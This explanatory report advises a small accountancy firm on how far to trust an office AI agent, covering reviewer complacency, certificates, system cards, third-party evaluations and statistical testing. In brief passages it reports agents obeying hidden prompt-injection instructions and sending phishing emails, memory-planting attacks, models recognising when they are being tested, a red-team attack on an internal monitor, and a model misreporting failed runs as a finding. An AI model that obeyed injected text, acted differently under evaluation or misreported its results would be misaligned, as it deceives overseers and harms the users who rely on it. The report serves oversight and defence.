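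*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports similar results for 113 people outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven. The figure is about 32% without one action that most of them didn't mind, phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Some may have approved the extra actions because they welcomed the help, rather than because they weren't paying attention.

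Another group first set a rule for each type of action: allow it, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Fewer interruptions didn't make them more careful. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the problem, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that. All the groups felt about equally in control.

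People who try to check an agent's work can still feel in control when they have missed its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent whose work contained defects that produced no visible error. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. An accountant could make a similar mistake by proofreading all 37 reminders for spelling without comparing the names with the list of clients who have extensions.

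Approval requests can also be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, commonly to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. An office agent that asks "Update 37 records?" gives its user about as little information.

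### Why inherited trust may never be corrected

People usually trust a tool little at first and more as they use it. The firm would read every letter a new trainee wrote in the first month, even if the trainee came from an excellent university, and would read fewer as the letters turned out to be good. But the partner checks the agent from the start as lightly as the firm would check a trainee whose letters had already proved good.

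Some direct evidence suggests that people restrict an agent less when its reputation is good. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to grant an agent permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. The question covered trust based on both experience and reputation, so the result doesn't show how much of it came from reputation. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that could be less capable.

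Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions a month for the firm and gets 1% of them, or 50, wrong. An employee who spots 80% of the errors she reads will find 40 if she reads every action. If she trusts the agent enough to read only one action in twenty, chosen at random, she will read 250 actions containing two or three errors and find two. She will miss the other 48.

The table adds a reviewer who reads as carelessly as Anthropic's testers and spots only 13.6% of errors. It treats errors as independent of one another.

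| Actions read | Errors spotted when read | Errors found per month | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 80% | 40 | almost 0 |
| All 5,000 | 13.6% | 7 | 0.1% |
| One in 20 | 80% | 2 | 13% |
| One in 20 | 13.6% | 0.3 | 71% |
| One in 100 | 80% | 0.4 | 67% |

If an agent makes 50 errors a month, someone who reads one in a hundred of its actions will find nothing wrong in two months out of three, even if she reads carefully. She will naturally take this as a sign that the agent is doing well, and may decide to read even less.

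A firm that had never heard of the provider would probably read everything the agent produced at first. It would find 40 errors in the first month and learn roughly how often the agent makes mistakes. It could then use that rate to decide whether to keep the agent, restrict it or switch it off. The accountants could use the same agent for years, with the same error rate, and believe it almost never makes a mistake.

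People lose trust in automation once they have seen it fail, as the students in the simulated smart home did when the living-room lights stopped working. Everyone in that experiment could see the lights, but a user may not notice when an agent sends a reminder to the wrong person, because it arrives in somebody else's inbox.

### When reading less is sensible

A firm shouldn't necessarily read everything its agent produces. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers were calling people complacent just for missing failures. Someone with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, and should look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure because they are looking elsewhere. Moray and Inagaki argued that people are complacent only if they check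 less often than the best strategy would require.

The firm can work out roughly what that requires. Reading an action is worth its cost c if

e × s × L > c

where e is the agent's error rate, s is the share of errors the reader spots and L is the average loss from an error nobody catches. Suppose reading an action takes 30 seconds of an employee's time at £30 an hour, so c is 25p. With e at 1% and s at 80%, reading pays if the average uncaught error costs more than £31.25.

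The number of errors an employee misses isn't enough to show whether she is complacent, because that also depends on how much the errors cost the firm. Reading all 5,000 actions would take about 42 hours and cost £1,250. It would save only £400 if the average error costs £10, so an employee who reads one action in twenty is behaving sensibly. If the average error costs £200, reading everything would save £8,000, and the same employee is complacent.

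To tell complacency from sensible sampling, a study therefore has to record what people looked at and how often, for example by tracking their eyes or logging which documents they opened. It also has to fix the error rate, the effort of looking and the penalty for a miss, so that people's behavior can be compared with the best strategy. The 1993 experiment measured detections. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson applied a model of optimal sampling to earlier results of this kind and found mixed evidence of complacency. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so.

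The objection is a good answer to loose claims of complacency, but it doesn't explain every case. The radiologists read every mammogram, not just a sample, and still followed the wrong suggestions. And a person who deliberately checks less should be less sure of the result, but the people in *Looks Fine to Me* weren't. Studies should probably record confidence as well.

An agent's average error rate does not always show how much of its work people need to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability.

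### What helps people keep checking

Planting errors is among the best-supported ways to keep people checking. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied people running a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might fail, though they still didn't check everything they needed to. The study also recorded which information people looked up before accepting a diagnosis, so it meets most of Moray and Inagaki's demands.

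Airports do something like this continuously by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners watch. The firm could slip a few wrong reminders into the drafts each month, with sending switched off for those, and count how many its employee catches. This would keep her looking, because there would be something to find. It would also replace the 80% in the calculation with a measured figure, which might be very different.

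Taking the work back from time to time also helps. In a 1996 experiment with the same kind of flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave the automated task back to people for ten minutes partway through, and afterwards those people were better at noticing the automation's failures. An accountant who writes one week's reminders by hand every couple of months will probably notice more mistakes when she goes back to reading the agent's, partly because she'll remember who has an extension.

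The results on accountability are less consistent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation-related errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, didn't reduce these errors. In an earlier study, telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance made little difference, and the pilots who double-checked were those who already felt responsible. The firm should at least avoid praising its reviewer for clearing the queue quickly.

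Another approach is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared designs of this sort with ordinary explanations of an AI's advice. The designs that made people think first reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked those designs least. The accountants could write down which clients need chasing before opening the agent's list, then look only at the differences. That takes more effort than reading drafts, but a missing extension would stand out.

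Explanations and confidence displays are more popular remedies, but less evidence supports them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally make people trust wrong recommendations more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences that began in January 2026, tests the combination of telling physicians how accurate the AI generally is and showing them colour-coded confidence signals for each case.

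The software can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people refused 13.6%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It may be much less useful against a well-written email addressed to the wrong person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticizes the commercial agents it examined because an AI reviewer was often the only alternative to constant permission requests, and users had little or no control over it.

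Whatever the method, the employee's attention is limited, so the firm should have her focus on actions where errors are likely or expensive. Suppose 25 of the agent's 50 errors are in the 250 actions that involve clients with similar names or special arrangements. If she reads those 250 and spots 80% of the errors, she will find 20. If she read 250 actions at random instead, she would find about two. She should also check a small random sample, in case the firm is wrong about where the errors are.

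### The cost of too little trust

There can also be too much checking. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting it). They say false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Users may learn to ignore an agent that asks permission for every trivial step, or they may turn it off.

Relying too little on automation can be as deadly as relying on it too much. Kahn and colleagues describe a case of bias against automation involving the US Navy's Aegis combat system. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack.

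For the accountants, disuse mostly means wasted time and avoidable mistakes. If they read all 5,000 actions, they spend 42 hours a month, which may be more time than the agent saves them. If they refuse to use the agent, employees have to write the reminders, and they also sometimes send letters to the wrong Mr Hughes. If employees got 2% wrong, the firm would make 100 errors a month before any checking, compared with the agent's 50. Few firms have counted their own errors, so the accountants should check a past month of their own reminders before they decide that the agent makes too many mistakes.

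## What do certificates, audits and published safety reports establish?

The accountants can't read everything the agent does, so they hope someone competent has already examined it. Most big providers have a web page, often titled "trust centre", with badges and downloadable audit reports. From it, the firm's administrator gets a security report, a certificate for AI management and a very long document about the model.

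A certificate, audit or published safety report may be genuine, recent and favourable without covering the agent. For each one, the firm should find out who examined what, when, and whether the examination included the agent.

### A clean security report and the wrong Mr Hughes

The security report is probably a SOC 2, a type of report devised by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In it, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, the procedures and safeguards meant to protect customers' data. Every SOC 2 covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity" (whether the system handles data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve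 months.

Suppose the accountants' provider has a Type 2 report for the year to 30 June 2026, and the auditor found no problems. The provider switched on the agent in October 2026, so the auditor could not have examined it.

Next year's audit report may well include the agent, but the auditor will mostly test controls rather than the agent's behaviour. One control might require an engineer to approve every change to the agent before release. If the auditor samples 25 changes and finds an approval for each, the report can accurately record no exceptions, even if the agent wrote to the wrong person every day that year.

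The report may also leave out the provider's subcontractors, possibly including the model developer. Auditors call this the carve-out method. The report normally lists controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as deciding who can open which folder. The auditor's clean opinion assumes that the firm operates these controls, even if its payroll folder has been open to all staff since 2019.

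Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents that work on their customer data. HubSpot lists SOC 2 among its credentials and had a security company test its defences, but it didn't publish the test's methods or results. A Breeze agent that starts automatically can act without anyone's approval, and a SOC 2 report doesn't show how well the agent will act.

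### Standards for managing AI, and for agents

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system. The company must have an AI policy, make somebody responsible for it, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and keep improving the management system. An outside body audits the company and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with annual checks. A company can certify one product line and leave out another, so the firm should read the certificate's scope.

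Even when the agent is in scope, the auditor examines how the company manages AI and doesn't test the agent on a set number of reminders. The certificate is worth having, but it doesn't show how well the agent performs. In the earlier calculation, it is evidence that the provider is careful, so it can raise the firm's confidence in the agent to at most 0.7.

Standards written for agents give more direct evidence about them. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires outside testers to attack the agent itself, for example with prompt injection, and to repeat the tests at least every three months. The company also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a reason to want accurate tests, because insurers have to pay the claims, but also a reason to want many certified customers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started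 a programme on agent standards in early 2026. These efforts are new, and customers should read the test results behind a certificate before giving it much weight.

### What developers publish about models and agents

The administrator's long document is a system card, in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, the tests it ran and the problems it found. (A model card is an older and usually shorter version.) The system card does at least cover the model's behaviour, but the developer chose the tests, and the card describes the model before the accountants' provider built it into the agent.

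Outsiders sometimes contribute to safety reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, did an unpaid assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's system card. It worked mainly from material Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. The assessment covered the model's ability to do AI research, which is not especially relevant to an accountancy firm.

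System cards also go out of date quickly. METR's *Updates* list a separate evaluation of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later. When a provider switches models, the old system card no longer describes the model its customers are using.

Few providers publish anything like this for their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents in the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, which is the latest. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The agents on business platforms did worst:

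| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business platforms | 66% |
| Web browsers | 60% |
| Chat assistants | 44% |

Only four of the 30 agents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had their own system cards. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party tests. Yet 25 had a documented compliance standard such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, so at least 20 had a standard but no disclosed internal safety results. Compliance standards this common can't help a customer much in telling good agents from bad ones.

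The Index probably makes matters look somewhat worse than they are. It uses public information, and providers often share audit reports only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. It also covers each agent but not the model inside it, so an agent could have mostly blank entries even if its model had a detailed system card. A blank doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. The Index describes the end of 2025, and some providers may have published more since then. But every company had four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

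### Tests by outsiders and governments

In a red-team exercise, people try to make a system fail, but the term doesn't specify which system. In October 2026, for example, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the internal monitoring that OpenAI uses on its own models. They found several new weaknesses, but the monitoring isn't a product that an office could buy. Gray Swan's tests of cheating and prompt injection are closer to the accountants' concerns.

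Government evaluators mostly test models for threats to national security, but some of their work is relevant to office agents. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of agents it had built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The centre hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents using leading American models, and some sent phishing emails inside the simulation. The centre belongs to a department that promotes American technology, so the comparison has a political side, and the models tested are now old. As with the tests for cheating by Britain's AI Security Institute, the evaluators supplied their own tools and tasks. Neither government has tested the agent on an office's own records, such as a client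 list in which two people share a surname.

### What the law makes providers tell customers

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed disclosure rules. The provider of a "high-risk" system must supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, how testers measured this, and when it may go wrong, which is much of what the accountants want to know. But the high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. An agent that chases clients for papers almost certainly doesn't qualify, although it might if the firm also used it to rank job applicants. Even for the listed uses, EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

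Since August 2025, another rule has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the models' abilities and limits for companies that build them into their products. The accountants' provider is entitled to that documentation, but the accountants aren't.

The rule most likely to affect an ordinary office agent took effect in August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Staufer and colleagues had found no documented default of disclosing this for 21 of the 30 agents they studied, and business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. The rule protects the firm's clients more than the firm, because the firm already knows it is using an agent.

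Other laws have different gaps. Data protection law in Britain and the EU requires a provider that handles personal data for a customer to demonstrate its compliance and allow audits. In practice, the provider often does this by sending its SOC 2 report. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. None of these laws requires the accountants' provider to disclose how often its agent emails the wrong client.

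### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Independent access can show whether a company's published account matches its internal one. Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of it in 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers catastrophic risks, including the possibility that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. It gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have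 been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording may have been literally true, but it understated the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

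Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then made its own estimate. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Their estimate from a benchmark index was 1.9 times, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when they included other developers' models.

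Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This leaves readers in the position Hardwig described, without the evidence but with good reason to think somebody has it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts that they were necessary to get the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

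Experts can also find faults with much less access. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Reviewers with such limited access can judge whether an argument is coherent, but they can't check it against the underlying records.

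None of this concerns office email, and no provider will give a forty-person firm eleven weeks in its building. But the difference between the public and private reports suggests that the firm should ask for the full SOC 2 report, which lists the tests that failed, rather than accept a badge or the short version that companies can publish.

### Who pays the examiner

Providers choose and pay their SOC 2 auditors, and can hire different ones the next year. Company audits work in much the same way. But auditors risk losing their licences and reputations if they do poor work.

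The best evidence that auditors' independence matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly moved some factories to a system in which auditors were assigned to them, received a fixed fee from a common pool and knew that others might recheck their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the fee. Software auditors in countries with stricter professional bodies may also behave better than Gujarat's auditors did under the old system.

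AI evaluators have partly avoided this problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the rule that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its November work, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August.

An auditor's dependence on a company can be social as well as financial. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that ties like these could force an accountant to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Two months after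 Gyges wrote this in September, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of its own progress, which is some evidence of METR's independence. But the redactions support the point about authority, since Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers would see.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that an auditor needs a definite claim to check and an accepted way to check it. Neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI, and better funding wouldn't solve that problem. Misdirected email is much easier to audit because anyone can define the error and count it, so the accountants' provider can't use immature science as an excuse.

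### Do labels track anything real?

A simple label would spare customers all this reading. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people to rate imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one. They trusted a product more when its label showed a higher level of data security and privacy. Products without a label got about the same ratings as those with a middling one.

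The follow-up experiment was more like real advertising. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people pictures of products with invented brand logos and, in some cases, an advertising slogan. Some products also had a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. A green light increased people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they would pay. The slogans made no difference, even for products without a light, so people evidently didn't treat "Listens. Thinks things through." as evidence of trustworthiness. The light didn't change how people rated the brand, but they had seen each brand with its light only once.

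Unlabelled products again got middling ratings, even though Pfeuffer had this time mixed them in with the labelled ones, so people could see that a light was missing. Milgrom's sceptical buyer, who assumes the worst of a seller that stays silent, would have rated them low. If customers treat real agents the same way, a provider that publishes nothing gets an average score, and one with bad results has good reason to withhold them.

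Pfeuffer concludes that the law should require labels with several levels. That could work if somebody can decide what the levels mean, but the experiment is also a warning, because a label that a provider hadn't earned would presumably have influenced participants just as much. Participants learned which seven criteria a traffic light stood for, but nobody had set a standard for green, and Pfeuffer paired lights with products at random. People who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the lights.

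Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was fairly easy to get, and a dubious site had more to gain from it than a trustworthy one. A rival scheme with stricter requirements did somewhat better. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly checks more than 1,000 times, and the company settled.

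A label is good evidence about a product only if the issuer tests the product and bad products fail. A customer can ask how many applicants the issuer has turned down and what happens to the label when the provider changes the model.

### Which documents bear most directly on the agent

The table ranks the documents by how directly they bear on what the agent will do in the version and setting the customer will use.

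| Document | Who examines what | Match with the customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside test of the agent | A testing company tries the finished agent on set tasks | Close, if the version, settings and tasks match |
| 2. System card for the agent | The provider tests its own agent | Close, but the provider picks the tests |
| 3. Outside or government test of the model | Evaluators test the model with their own tools | Partial, without the provider's instructions and prompts |
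| 4. System card for the model | The developer tests its own model | Partial, and the developer picks the tests |
| 5. Company risk report | The developer, sometimes with reviewers, assesses catastrophic risks | Slight |
| 6. ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body audits how the company manages AI | Indirect |
| 7. SOC 2 report | An accounting firm tests controls over data | Indirect, and the agent may be out of scope |

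The order would be very different for another question. A firm that wants to know whether its files are safe should start with the SOC 2 report and can ignore most of the rest. The age of the evidence can also change the order. A test of last year's agent, with a model the provider has since replaced, may be less useful than the system card for the current model.

The administrator came back with documents from rows 4, 6 and 7, which is probably typical for a business platform. She can ask the account manager for a document from row 1 or 2, which would show a test of this agent on something like client email, with its present model and the settings the firm will use. She should also ask for the number of attempts and errors. If the account manager sends the SOC 2 report again, the firm should assume that it has no evidence yet about how the agent behaves.

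## How much testing of one's own is enough, and for which permissions?

If the provider has no test of its agent on work like the firm's, the accountants can run one themselves. They should probably do so even if the provider has one, because only the firm can try the agent on its own client list, folders and instructions.

### Testing an agent on one's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has done this with its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed picking tasks that people regularly do, trying AI on them, and repeating the test later to see how much the AI has improved. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger version from October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about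 as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models against the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The two highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them. The paper counts that as failing, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models being studied. An office agent would make the same kind of mistake if it failed to open a folder and reported that the client hadn't sent any papers.

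Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. The index would not have helped a customer choose between them, even though the choice made a large difference on Epoch's tasks. Epoch used few tasks and graded the work by hand, so some of the 17 points may reflect which tasks it chose. The same model also might not do better in the accountants' office.

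Epoch's testing also showed that Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

Offices also differ in small ways that a benchmark can miss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The tests measured, among other things, whether an agent still succeeds when a date appears in another format, or when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The accountants have their own date formats and phrases, and a benchmark score doesn't show how well the agent handles them.

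### Deciding what counts as a failure

The firm has to define failure before it can count failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that the definition should cover unacceptable methods as well as wrong results. By that standard, an agent fails if it reads the payroll folder while writing a reminder, even if the reminder is perfect. They also count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks the information it needs and asks a person. So the agent passes if it asks which Mr Hughes the partner means. But an agent could then pass every trial by asking about every client, so the firm should also count the questions.

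### What a run of clean trials supports

If the agent handles 300 reminders in a trial without an error, its true error rate could still be above zero, and the firm can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

If the agent fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

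(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an error, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would get through all 300 only about one time in twenty.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a drug's trials had it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study planned around 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. The approximation is poor for small samples, and *Systematic reviews of adverse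 effects* recommends it only for more than 30 patients. For 30 or fewer, the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* is better and no harder to use with a calculator.

### When acting without review pays

Whether 1% is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let G be what the firm gains when the agent acts correctly without review, and L what it loses when the agent gets it wrong. If the error rate is e, acting without review pays on average when (1 − e) × G > e × L, which rearranges to

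e < G ÷ (G + L)

If a correct reminder saves £2 of an employee's time and a wrong one costs £500, the agent is worth using only if its error rate is below 2 ÷ 502, or about 0.4%. At that rate, 1,000 reminders would include 996 correct ones that save £1,992 and four wrong ones that cost £2,000. By the rule of three, the firm needs about 750 trials without an error to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below the threshold. The cost of a wrong reminder should include the harm to clients, which a provider's promise to compensate the firm may not cover.

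The table keeps the gain at £2 and changes the cost of a mistake. It allows 30 seconds to check each trial.

| Cost of a wrong action | Error rate must be below | Clean trials needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 9% | 33 | 17 minutes |
| £500 | 0.4% | 750 | 6 hours |
| £5,000 | 0.04% | 7,500 | 63 hours |
| £50,000 | 0.004% | 75,000 | 625 hours |

A firm can check 750 trials in a day. To check 75,000, it would have to read everything an agent did for 15 months, at 5,000 actions a month, and hope that the provider changed nothing in that time. A firm can't test enough to justify granting a permission when a mistake would cost £50,000, so it should withhold the permission or have someone review each action.

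Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. Rabanser and colleagues cite the FAA's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe to demonstrate that rate through test flights alone, so engineers also analyse how parts fail and design aircraft to survive those failures.

A firm that only wants to come out ahead on average may not need 95% confidence. Someone who starts with no idea of the error rate and then sees n clean trials should expect a rate of about 1 ÷ (n + 2). (Subjective logic gives the same answer with a base rate of 0.5.) The expected rate falls below 0.4% after about 250 trials, instead of the 750 needed for 95% confidence. But this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the firm's future work, which is seldom true, so the stricter standard provides a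 sensible margin. For the £50,000 mistake, even the looser standard requires 25,000 trials.

The strict test also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing 750 trials without a failure. If the firm will allow one failure, it should decide that before starting and run about 1,200 trials. It shouldn't exclude a failure afterwards by calling it a fluke.

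Even after the agent passes the test, it may be worth reading its reminders. The threshold marks where using the agent without review becomes better than not using it, but the firm can also use the agent and read what it writes. If reading a reminder costs 25p and catches 80% of errors, it pays for itself whenever the error rate is above 0.0625%. The firm would need 4,800 trials without an error to rule out a rate that high. Reading is worth much less once the reader's attention lapses, because they catch fewer errors.

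### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula assumes the trials are independent. But when the partner tells the agent to chase everyone who is late, one misreading can make all 37 reminders wrong. If 750 correct reminders came from only 20 instructions, the firm may have only 20 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 14%. It would learn more by testing several hundred differently worded instructions, with a few reminders for each.

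Adding a second agent as a checker helps less than one might expect. If each agent independently missed one error in 100, both would miss only one in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the firm can't multiply the two rates.

Repeating one case many times shows how consistent the agent is. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is now its success rate over repeated attempts. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails with the same ten clients is easier to manage than one that fails as often at random, because an employee can take over those ten.

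A clean average can also hide errors in rare cases. If only 12 of the 750 reminders involved a client who had agreed an extension by phone, the exact upper limit on the error rate for such clients is 22%. The firm should include plenty of awkward cases in its test and count them separately, because including so many would distort the average error rate. It should also keep severe failures out of any average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still score well.

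*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before concluding that there were none. The firm needs about 940 apparently clean trials, not 750, if the accountant who checks them spots 80% of errors, and about 5,500 if she spots only 13.6%, like the testers who let dangerous commands through.

Hostile messages are a worse problem, because the rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble past ones and an attacker picks cases that don't. Even 10,000 clean trials on ordinary mail are no evidence about a message with hidden instructions. Pan and colleagues describe attacks that plant text in an agent's memory, where it can steer what the agent does later. The firm could hire someone to test the agent with attacks, but a limit outside the model is more dependable. If the mail system lets the agent write only to addresses already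 on the client list, a hidden instruction can't make it email a stranger.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model needs no such software to notice that a client list full of invented names looks odd. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people. That doesn't prove that an office agent would be more or less careful in a test. The easiest precaution is to test the agent on real work, with an employee approving each message before it goes out.

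### When to test again

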